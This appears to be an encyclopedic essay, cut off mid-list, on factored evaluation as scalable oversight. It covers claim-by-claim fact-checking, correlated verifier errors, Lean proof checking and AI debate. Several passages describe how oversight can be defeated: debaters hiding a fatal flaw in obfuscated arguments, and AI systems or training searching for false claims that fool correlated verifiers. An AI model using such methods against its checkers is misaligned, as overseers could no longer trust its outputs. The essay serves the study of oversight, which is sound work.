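# Long-form fact-checking as a test of factored evaluation for overseeing AI

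## Factored evaluation and claim-by-claim fact-checking

In claim-by-claim fact-checking, a person or program splits a long text into short statements, checks each one against evidence and combines the verdicts into a judgement of the whole. Since 2023 researchers have used it mainly to measure how often large language models get facts wrong. The method has the same structure as factored evaluation, a proposal from AI safety research in which people with limited time and knowledge would supervise very capable AI systems by judging their work in small pieces. Factored evaluation has been used most in fact-checking, although most of the people using it there had other purposes in mind.

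### The problem of scalable oversight

Developers train many AI systems by having people rate their outputs, so that the systems learn to produce outputs that rate well. This works only while the person rating can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the overseer could not judge well unaided. The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept, reject or reward an output. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system does, and cannot simply redo its reasoning.

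*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Waiting to see how a policy turns out takes years, which makes learning from the results very slow. One could instead reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

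Giving the overseer a chatbot to consult does not obviously solve this. In Anthropic's experiment, people who questioned an unreliable assistant answered more accurately than the assistant did alone or than they did unaided. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, along with a model that was right on three questions in four. After talking to the model, the participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The researchers also reanalysed the Anthropic data and concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the earlier gain, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

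### Factored cognition

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which the overseer breaks a hard question into smaller ones. In their example, which compares two designs for a city's transit system, copies of an AI system take separate questions (what each design would cost, which groups of riders it would serve badly, what could go wrong) and a human weighs the answers. The developers then train the system to match the answers of the whole team, and use copies of the improved system in the next team. The scheme assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of the system so that they do better than one copy alone. The 2018 experiments left that assumption mostly untested, because they used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the human with a hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can decompose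 interesting real-world tasks.

Ought, a nonprofit research group, set out to test the human side. It called the general idea factored cognition, which means doing a complex piece of thinking as many small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand out 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of subjective time but replies to you at once, and each has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. The question is what you still couldn't answer. This way of working is demanding because no single contributor understands the whole problem. In 2018 Ought described the pieces as "small, mostly context-free", and a good deal depends on how much context they still need.

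### Splitting the task or splitting the judgement

Ought's 2018 experiments used factored generation, in which participants break a task into easier tasks, hand those out, and combine the results into an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which someone else produces the answer by any method and the participants split only the work of judging it. Ought gave the example of asking which nouns a sentence contains. A participant in factored generation has to list the nouns, while a participant in factored evaluation picks the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat".

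Some of the reasons for the change were practical. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if experts can already give good answers, there is little reason to reproduce their ability by combining many small steps. In particular, Ought wanted to keep using machine-learning systems trained end to end (on the whole task, with no prescribed intermediate steps), as long as someone could evaluate their output.

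Another reason Ought moved towards evaluation was that splitting up questions took so long. A reading-comprehension question that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours to answer in parts. To save time, Ought let fully informed experts answer the less interesting branches of a problem. The next step would have been to let an adversary choose which branches to explore, and the adversary would have won if it found a place where the splitting failed. Ought noticed that such an experiment was already close to factored evaluation.

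The remaining reason matters most for training AI. Factored generation produces demonstrations of good behaviour, which would be enough if learners could copy them exactly. But real learners copy imperfectly, and the developer can't tell from a demonstration alone which of two imperfect copies is worse. The developer therefore also needs a way to measure how far the system's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. Factored evaluation doesn't require this extra measure, because a judgement that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a reward signal.

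Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, explained in a 2019 talk how such judging might work when the judge knows very little. Someone who wears glasses asks whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because the operation pays for itself over ten years. The patient cannot tell which answer is better, since waiting for the outcome doesn't help and the full reasoning depends on knowledge the patient lacks. But the patient can look at a recent clinical trial and judge which of two summaries of it is accurate. Factored evaluation tries to connect the hard question to enough easy questions like this one that answering them settles it.

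One strategy from the 2019 experiments, credited to Erol Can Akbaba, was called Claim Validation. It split each expert's answer into distinct claims, and had the experts supply evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence was better. Ought considered none of its strategies sufficient alone, and had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably. Fact-checking software today uses recognisably the same procedure, but one large difference is the source of the evidence. In Ought's experiments, the judge received evidence through the experts, one of whom was trying to trick the judge. The experts could choose their quotations but not forge them. Fact-checking software takes its evidence from an encyclopedia or a search engine, which is not a party to the dispute.

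### How the pipeline works

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the usual design as four stages: decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate. An invented biography illustrates each stage.

> Edda Torvik was a Norwegian botanist. She grew up in Bergen and studied in Leipzig. She published a survey of alpine mosses in 1904. She died in Oslo in 1939.

Suppose that an encyclopedia article on Torvik confirms all of this, except that it dates the survey to 1907.

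| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edda Torvik was Norwegian. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik was a botanist. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik grew up in Bergen. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik studied in Leipzig. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik published a survey of alpine mosses. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik's survey of alpine mosses came out in 1904. | gives 1907 | not supported |
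| Edda Torvik died in Oslo. | agrees | supported |
| Edda Torvik died in 1939. | agrees | supported |

In the first stage, a language model rewrites the four sentences as eight claims, each a short statement that someone can judge true or false by itself. The model has to replace pronouns with names as well as split sentences at conjunctions, because three of the four sentences begin with "She", and a search for "She died in Oslo" would find nothing useful. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives a similar example about Albert Einstein. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves a second half that begins "He received the Nobel Prize", which nobody can verify alone until the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

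Next, the program looks up evidence for each claim. Hu and colleagues retrieved the top three Wikipedia articles for one of their datasets and the top ten Google results for the others. The verifier, meaning the person or model that judges a single part, then receives one claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. For the sixth claim, the verifier only has to recognize that 1904 and 1907 are different years, which requires no knowledge of botany or of the rest of Torvik's career.

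The last stage needs an aggregation rule to turn the eight verdicts into one verdict on the biography. Counting supported claims gives seven out of eight, or 87.5%. Under a weakest-link rule, the biography fails because one claim fails. Hu and colleagues used a rule between these two. They had verifiers score each claim from 0 to 1 and accepted the text if the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, was above 0.5. If the verifier gave the false date 0.05 and every other claim 0.95, the ordinary average would be 0.84 and the harmonic mean 0.29. Depending on the rule, the same eight verdicts can therefore rate the biography as mostly accurate or as unsupported. The average is probably fine for comparing two chatbots, but it is less useful to a historian who wants to cite the date of the survey.

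### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version, and *ElementCheck* (2026) credits them as the first to propose checking long texts by atomic claims. They chose units smaller than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For a text *y* with a set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

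$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the fraction of claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers, and it can raise this score by refusing more often or by saying less. The score also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give an example biography of Mary I of England that scores well but never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

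The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the texts and Wikipedia as the source because the pair satisfies these assumptions fairly well. They paid freelancers to check biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost about $4 each to check.

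Even here, some claims could not be checked on their own. The freelancers could mark a claim as irrelevant if, for instance, it depended on an earlier claim that had turned out to be unsupported. If a biography gives Torvik a twin sister who never existed, a checker can't sensibly verify what she did for a living. Irrelevant claims made up 8% to 15% of the labels for the three systems, counting refusals in the total, and they stay in the denominator of the score.

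To avoid paying $4 for each human evaluation, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim. They report an error below 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so mistakes on single claims can cancel out. The figure also comes from whichever variant did best for each system tested. The variant built on LLaMA 7B, a small open model, came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. Using ChatGPT as the verifier gave better judgments of individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting false ones. This hardly matters for ranking systems, but it matters a good deal to an overseer deciding whether to trust one document.

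SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared in 2024 and replaces the fixed source with web search, so it can handle topics well beyond biography. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), a language model splits the response into self-contained facts, decides which are relevant to the prompt, and checks those through repeated Google searches, writing each query and reasoning about the results. SAFE then counts the supported, unsupported and irrelevant facts.

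The open web is a messier source than Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that SAFE issues five queries per fact and sees only the snippets on the results page, which often repeat each other and lack context. In one example, misleading snippets led SAFE to treat the film *City of God* as having had 50 Academy Award nominations. Claims that fail the relevance check never get a verdict, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) relays the objection that the check throws out many claims that could have been verified.

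### Two readings of the record

Outside claim-by-claim fact-checking, there is little evidence about decomposed oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Claim-by-claim fact-checking has years of published results, which can be read in two ways.

One reading is that claim checking shows decomposed oversight working. A verifier that sees one claim and a few passages can help grade a text it never reads as a whole, and it can be much weaker than the text's author. Min and colleagues used their LLaMA 7B variant to score 13 sets of biographies, one written by humans and the rest by models including GPT-4. Across the sets, its scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the ChatGPT variant. Checking the 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000. If this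 reading is right, extending the method to plans or research mostly requires finding good ways to split them.

The other reading is that claim checking works because factual claims are easy to check separately, and that the splitting itself contributes little. A patient reader could check a whole biography against Wikipedia unaided, so the task was never beyond the overseer. Min and colleagues say that FActScore does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, and may not suit human-written text that includes deliberate or implicit deception. That last exclusion is a problem for overseeing AI systems that might deceive. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was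 about but left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also considers splitting hard-to-judge research tasks into easier ones, and says it is unclear whether existing proposals work for such tasks.

The two readings have the same implications for biographies but different ones for texts whose claims depend on each other, or whose evidence is as hard to assess as the text itself. If the first reading is right, claim-by-claim checking should also work for a long argument or a research plan once someone has worked out how to divide it. If the second is right, checkers will sometimes approve work in which every checked claim is true but the conclusion is wrong.

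## When checking the parts amounts to checking the whole

An overseer can replace one judgement of a whole text with many judgements of its parts if five conditions hold. Someone must be able to judge each part correctly from that part and a small, stated context (local checkability). Every serious fault of the whole must appear as a fault in at least one part that someone checks (coverage). Each check must be reliable and use few resources. The overseer must know which rule turns verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. The errors that remain must be acceptable for the way the overseer uses that verdict. Biographies meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

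### How well biographies meet the conditions

A checker can judge most claims in a biography from one passage. Once a program has replaced the pronouns, for example, one passage about Edda Torvik is enough to judge whether she died in Oslo. Some claims require more context. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that their freelancers had marked as unsupported. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For another seven, the checker had to read an entire page, because the evidence against the claim was that the page never mentioned it. One of these claims was that Julia Faye had a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. Reading whole pages is more work than comparing two dates, but the checker still knows which pages to read.

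Coverage depends on what the overseer counts as a fault. If the overseer wants to know what fraction of the claims are true, coverage holds almost by definition, provided the program extracts all of them. It fails if the overseer wants to know whether a biography gives a fair picture of someone's life. Suppose Torvik forged half her moss specimens, and a biography lists her degrees and publications accurately but leaves out the forgery. Every claim passes, and nobody who receives the claims one at a time has any reason to look into the specimens.

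Human checks are fairly cheap and fairly reliable. Checking a biography of 26 to 41 claims costs $4, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of the texts to two freelancers, who agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people can misread the same page in the same way. Of the 30 unsupported claims in the sample, three were labelling mistakes, and five were subjective statements that PerplexityAI had often copied from Wikipedia.

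Min and colleagues were free to choose how to combine the verdicts on single claims into a score for a biography. They chose an average, so averaging is correct by definition. The overseer of a bridge design can't choose the rule, because whether one bad weld brings down the bridge depends on the design. The overseer has to find out which welds matter before the verdicts on single welds are of much use.

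Users differ most in how many leftover errors they can tolerate. Someone ranking chatbots can tolerate more than a historian who needs one date. An overseer deciding whether to let an AI system act on a plan may not be able to tolerate even one, if that error would cause harm.

### Three meanings of independence

The claims in a biography are reliably independent in only one of at least three relevant senses, so saying that they are "independent" is too vague to explain why biographies suit the method.

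Two claims are statistically independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Claims in model-written biographies are far from independent. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became rarer in its training data. If the first five claims about an obscure botanist are false, the sixth probably is too. Accuracy also fell towards the end of each text, which the researchers attribute partly to early errors leading to later ones.

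A checker can still look up the sixth claim without knowing the first five. Splitting up the work depends on this kind of independence, and statistical independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reports that the first landed heads and that the second landed the same way as the first. The two reports are statistically independent, but checking the second requires knowing how both coins landed.

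The third meaning is that the verifiers' errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the others no more likely. Their errors may not be independent even when the claims are unrelated and easy to check separately, because the verifiers may share a source. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that correctly listed one debut award for the film *Kick* in a table, while a sentence elsewhere on the page referred to various awards. Any number of verifiers who retrieve only that sentence will accept the same false claim.

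### How errors add up

The weakest-link rule seems the natural choice for an overseer who cares about safety, and Ought used it in its experiments with human judges. The trouble is that the verifier's own mistakes accumulate. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes on different claims are independent, the probability that it rejects at least one claim in a completely correct text of 30 claims is

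$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

So the overseer would throw out about four in five perfect biographies of ordinary length. The problem gets worse with longer texts and better with more careful verifiers:

| Claims in a fully correct text | Rejected if the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims | If it wrongly rejects 1% | If it wrongly rejects 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
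| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The rule also gives less protection against a planted lie than it appears to. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of false claims, and a text contains 29 true claims and one lie. The text passes only if the verifier accepts all 30 claims, which happens about 4.5% of the time. If the verifier never rejected a true claim, the text would pass 20% of the time, because the result would depend only on the verdict about the lie. The drop from 20% to 4.5% comes entirely from true claims being wrongly rejected, and the same errors would make most honest texts of that length fail.

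These figures change if the verifier's mistakes come in clusters. Suppose that for 5% of people the program retrieves an article about someone else with the same name, and the verifier then rejects every claim. It still rejects 5% of true claims overall, but the weakest-link rule now rejects only 5% of correct texts. Clustering does harm when the verifier accepts false claims. If a text contains three false claims, the verifier accepts all three 0.8% of the time if its mistakes are independent, and 20% of the time if it always accepts or rejects the three together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines this kind of correlation in a training method that compares several answers to the same problem. Adding more verifiers does not address the correlation, because it lies within one verifier's judgements. Some of it may arise because certain problems are harder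 than others.

Averages are much more forgiving. Take a large set of claims of which 90% are true, and a verifier that accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The share it accepts is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

The score is off by only two and a half points, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. An overseer who knows the verifier's error rates can also undo the rest of the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. If *p* is the share of claims the verifier accepts, *a* the share of true claims it accepts and *b* the share of false claims it accepts, the estimated share of true claims is

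$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.875 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} = 0.90$$

With these error rates, the uncorrected score is too low when more than 80% of the claims are true and too high when fewer are. For example, a system with 42.5% of its claims true (InstructGPT's score) would get about 52%. The uncorrected scores therefore understate the difference between good and bad systems, but they still rank the systems correctly if the verifier's error rates are the same for both.

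To learn the error rates, the overseer needs a sample of hand-labelled claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims in the sample, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula implies a margin of about five percentage points either way in this example, however many claims the verifier then checks. The margin grows as *a* and *b* get closer together. When they are equal, the verdicts carry no information about truth, and the formula divides by zero.

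More seriously, a verifier's error rates may depend on whose work it is checking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. On biology, one grader's gap between *a* and *b* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the score by about eleven. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was the better one.

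This matters for training, because training changes the system whose work the verifier checks. Suppose developers reward a system for its score, and it starts producing more falsehoods that the verifier misses. The verifier now accepts 70% of its false claims instead of 20%, and the share of true claims has fallen from 90% to 70%. The new score is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.875, the same as before. Correcting it with the old error rates still gives an estimate of 90% true claims. The overseer won't see the decline unless someone labels a fresh sample by hand.

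Even a correct average doesn't show which claims are false. In a biography with 27 true claims and three false ones, the original verifier would on average reject one or two true claims and accept 0.6 false ones. It would have a 49% chance of accepting at least one false claim.

### The product rule

Some verifiers give a probability for each claim instead of a yes or no. The obvious way to get the probability that the whole text is correct is to multiply them:

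$$P(\text{all true}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, scored summaries this way, assuming "for simplicity" that the claims were independent. The assumption here is about the truth of the claims, and the rule also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. If 30 claims are each 95% likely to be true, the product is 21%. (The weakest-link calculation also used 0.95 to the power of 30, but there 0.95 described how often the verifier accepts a true claim.)

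For biographies, multiplying the probabilities of the individual claims will usually underestimate the chance that the whole text is correct. Suppose a model gets every claim right about famous people and 90% right about obscure ones, and half its subjects are famous. A verifier that can't tell the two groups apart gives every claim a probability of 95%, which is accurate on average. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 21% chance that a 30-claim biography has no errors. The real figure is about 52%, because the half of the biographies that are about famous people have no errors. If we know only that each of the 30 claims is 95% likely to be right, the chance that the whole biography is right could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

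There is an exact version that makes no assumption of independence:

$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_n) = P(a_1) \times P(a_2 \mid a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of a claim given that all the earlier ones are true. To use it, the overseer has to ask the verifier a different question: if everything before this claim is correct, how likely is this claim to be true? The verifier then needs the earlier claims as well, or at least those that bear on the one it is judging. In a long text, this context may no longer be small.

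### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

An overseer with an unreliable verifier might add more verifiers. If three verifiers each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three err together with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all three err together 20% of the time, so the two extra verifiers add nothing. A majority vote of the three errs 10.4% of the time in the independent case and 20% in the correlated one.

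Language models are a long way from the independent case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one erred, another erred too 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent verifiers:

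$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

A majority vote of three independent verifiers, each 92% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time. The majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

Similar evidence comes from a task much closer to fact-checking than choosing between two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A fact-checking verifier does much the same when it compares a claim with a passage. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is too low for an overseer to treat their agreement as near-certainty. However, Kohli took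 the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the developer made almost no difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 among strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's models. Weaker models did make different mistakes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent verifiers from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models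 from different companies.

Even when verifiers make errors independently, using several of them gives less protection if the author of a text can choose what to write. The figure of 0.8% applies to a typical false claim. An AI system that can try 100 different false claims, each with a 0.8% chance of fooling all three verifiers, has about a 55% chance of finding at least one that fools them all. Training can amount to such a search, since it rewards whatever the verifiers accept.

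### Computer-checked proof

If decomposition only worked for claims that people can check without each other, it would be of little use for reasoning, where almost every step rests on earlier ones. Mathematics provides a test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has undergone an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in a computer language, of which Lean is the most popular among them, and a program checks every step. Here is a very short proof, in ordinary notation, that the square of an even number is divisible by 4:

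| Line | Statement | Premises it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *n* is an even whole number. | assumption |
| 2 | *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. | line 1, the definition of "even" |
| 3 | *n*² = 4*k*² | line 2 |
| 4 | *n*² is divisible by 4. | line 3, the definition of "divisible" |

The lines depend on one another completely, so if line 2 were false, nobody would have a reason to believe line 3. But someone checking line 4 doesn't need to know whether line 3 is true or how the author arrived at it, only that line 4 follows from line 3 and the definition. If the author had written "divisible by 8" instead, a checker who saw only lines 3 and 4 could reject the step. If every line follows from the premises cited for it, the last line must be true whenever the assumption is. A long proof works the same way, and its author can cite theorems from a library instead of proving them again.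 Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems.

Claims can be checked locally if each can be checked independently of the others, but this independence isn't necessary. A step that depends on other claims can also be checked locally if it comes with a complete list of its premises that is short enough for the checker to handle. The checker judges whether the step follows from those premises, and other checks cover the premises themselves.

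Formal proof also meets most of the other conditions better than a biography does. The weakest-link rule is exactly right, because one invalid step leaves the theorem unproved. Checking every step covers all of the reasoning, because a proof can't be invalid unless at least one of its steps is. Checking is also fast. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

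A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The number theorist Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it while working with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published only Lean code, with no paper. The code was 17 million lines long, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the proof as AI-written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the result. The communities also said they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof, so certification had not required anyone to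 understand those ideas first.

Checking a proof of this size requires an extremely reliable verifier. If a checker wrongly rejected an average of one line in a million, with independent errors, it would have about a one in 24 million chance of accepting all 17 million lines of a correct proof. Language models that check claims are far less reliable than this task requires. Proof checkers are reliable enough because they apply fixed rules to statements with exact meanings.

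They can still fail, though. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how two separately written checkers accepted the same false proof because of two unrelated bugs, which developers have since fixed. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura notes that faults in the software used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so his colleagues made a version in another programming language, where the same fault is unlikely to recur. The Lean developers are deliberately trying to make their verifiers' errors independent.

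The remaining weak point is the statement of the theorem, because a checker can establish that the code proves some statement, but not that it is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader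 who saw only that it compiled could easily assume so.

Someone therefore has to read the statement as a whole and compare it with what the mathematicians meant. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. It can be much harder for other theorems. An AI-produced proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

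Arguments in ordinary language rarely list their premises. An author who recommends a policy may rely on a forecast from ten pages earlier, a definition that has shifted slightly since the introduction, and several things that seemed too obvious to write down. Researchers have a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the question, the established facts and the claims before it. But someone still has to work out what each step relies on. If they miss a premise, a checker may approve a step that looks sound only because that premise is hidden.

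## Arguments whose flaw is hard to find in any single step

A false step can also go unnoticed even when it is stated openly, if the argument has too many steps for anyone to check. Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two AI systems to argue with each other while a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the change, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute moves to one step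 of that function, then to a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge only has to look up the version. This is factored evaluation in which an opponent picks the part that the judge sees, and it saves a lot of checking if the opponent knows where the flaw is.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems that were hard for the judges. They found ways to stop several tricks, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was wrong.

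Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose a debater wants to argue that a cracked dam is safe when it isn't. They claim that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, and that if the number is even, the dam is safe. In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Since the dam is unsafe, exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody can say which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using other unknown facts, and exactly one of the four resulting claims will be false. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, only one of which is false.

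No judge would be fooled by the stars example, so a real debater needs unknowns that sound relevant. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. Barnes and Christiano thought this worked for all the physics questions they had been studying.

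The judge is stuck because a flawed argument can look much the same as a sound one. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. If nobody has any idea which one, each step looks 99% likely to be true. A judge who examines one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to examine 95 steps to have a 95% chance. Now suppose another 100-step argument is sound, but an opponent insists that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a debater who defends it, and an opponent who doubts it but can't point to a mistake. Multiplying the 100 probabilities gives 37% for both arguments, although only the second is sound.

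A judge can sometimes recognise a dishonest argument by its style. For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. To say which claim is false, the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could still recognise this argument as dishonest, because the opponent can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But experts are often suspicious of an argument because they have seen many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey to a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In two that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least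 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

An overseer could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument by checking every step, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can follow may be too long for even an AI system to write out. Checking a sample of the steps takes less work but will probably miss the false one. If the steps are as hard as factoring large numbers, the checks are also unreliable. Formal proofs largely avoid the problem because a program can check every line.

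Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. A fact-checked biography is usually both. It has 30 or so claims, so the checker can look up all of them, and one false claim lowers the score by about three points without affecting the rest. The evidence also comes from outside the biography, so the author can't turn the question of when Edda Torvik died into a question about prime numbers. But some short claims are still hard to check. For example, the claim that Torvik was the first to describe a certain moss is false if any earlier botanist described it, and the checker may not know where to look. The problem is much worse in philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes obfuscation as at least as relevant there as in other fields, and its scoring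 includes a clarity rating partly for this reason.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, a prover called Alice, defends an answer. The other, an estimator called Bob, only has to assign probabilities.

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial reward, which on average is larger if Bob's probability favours Alice's answer.
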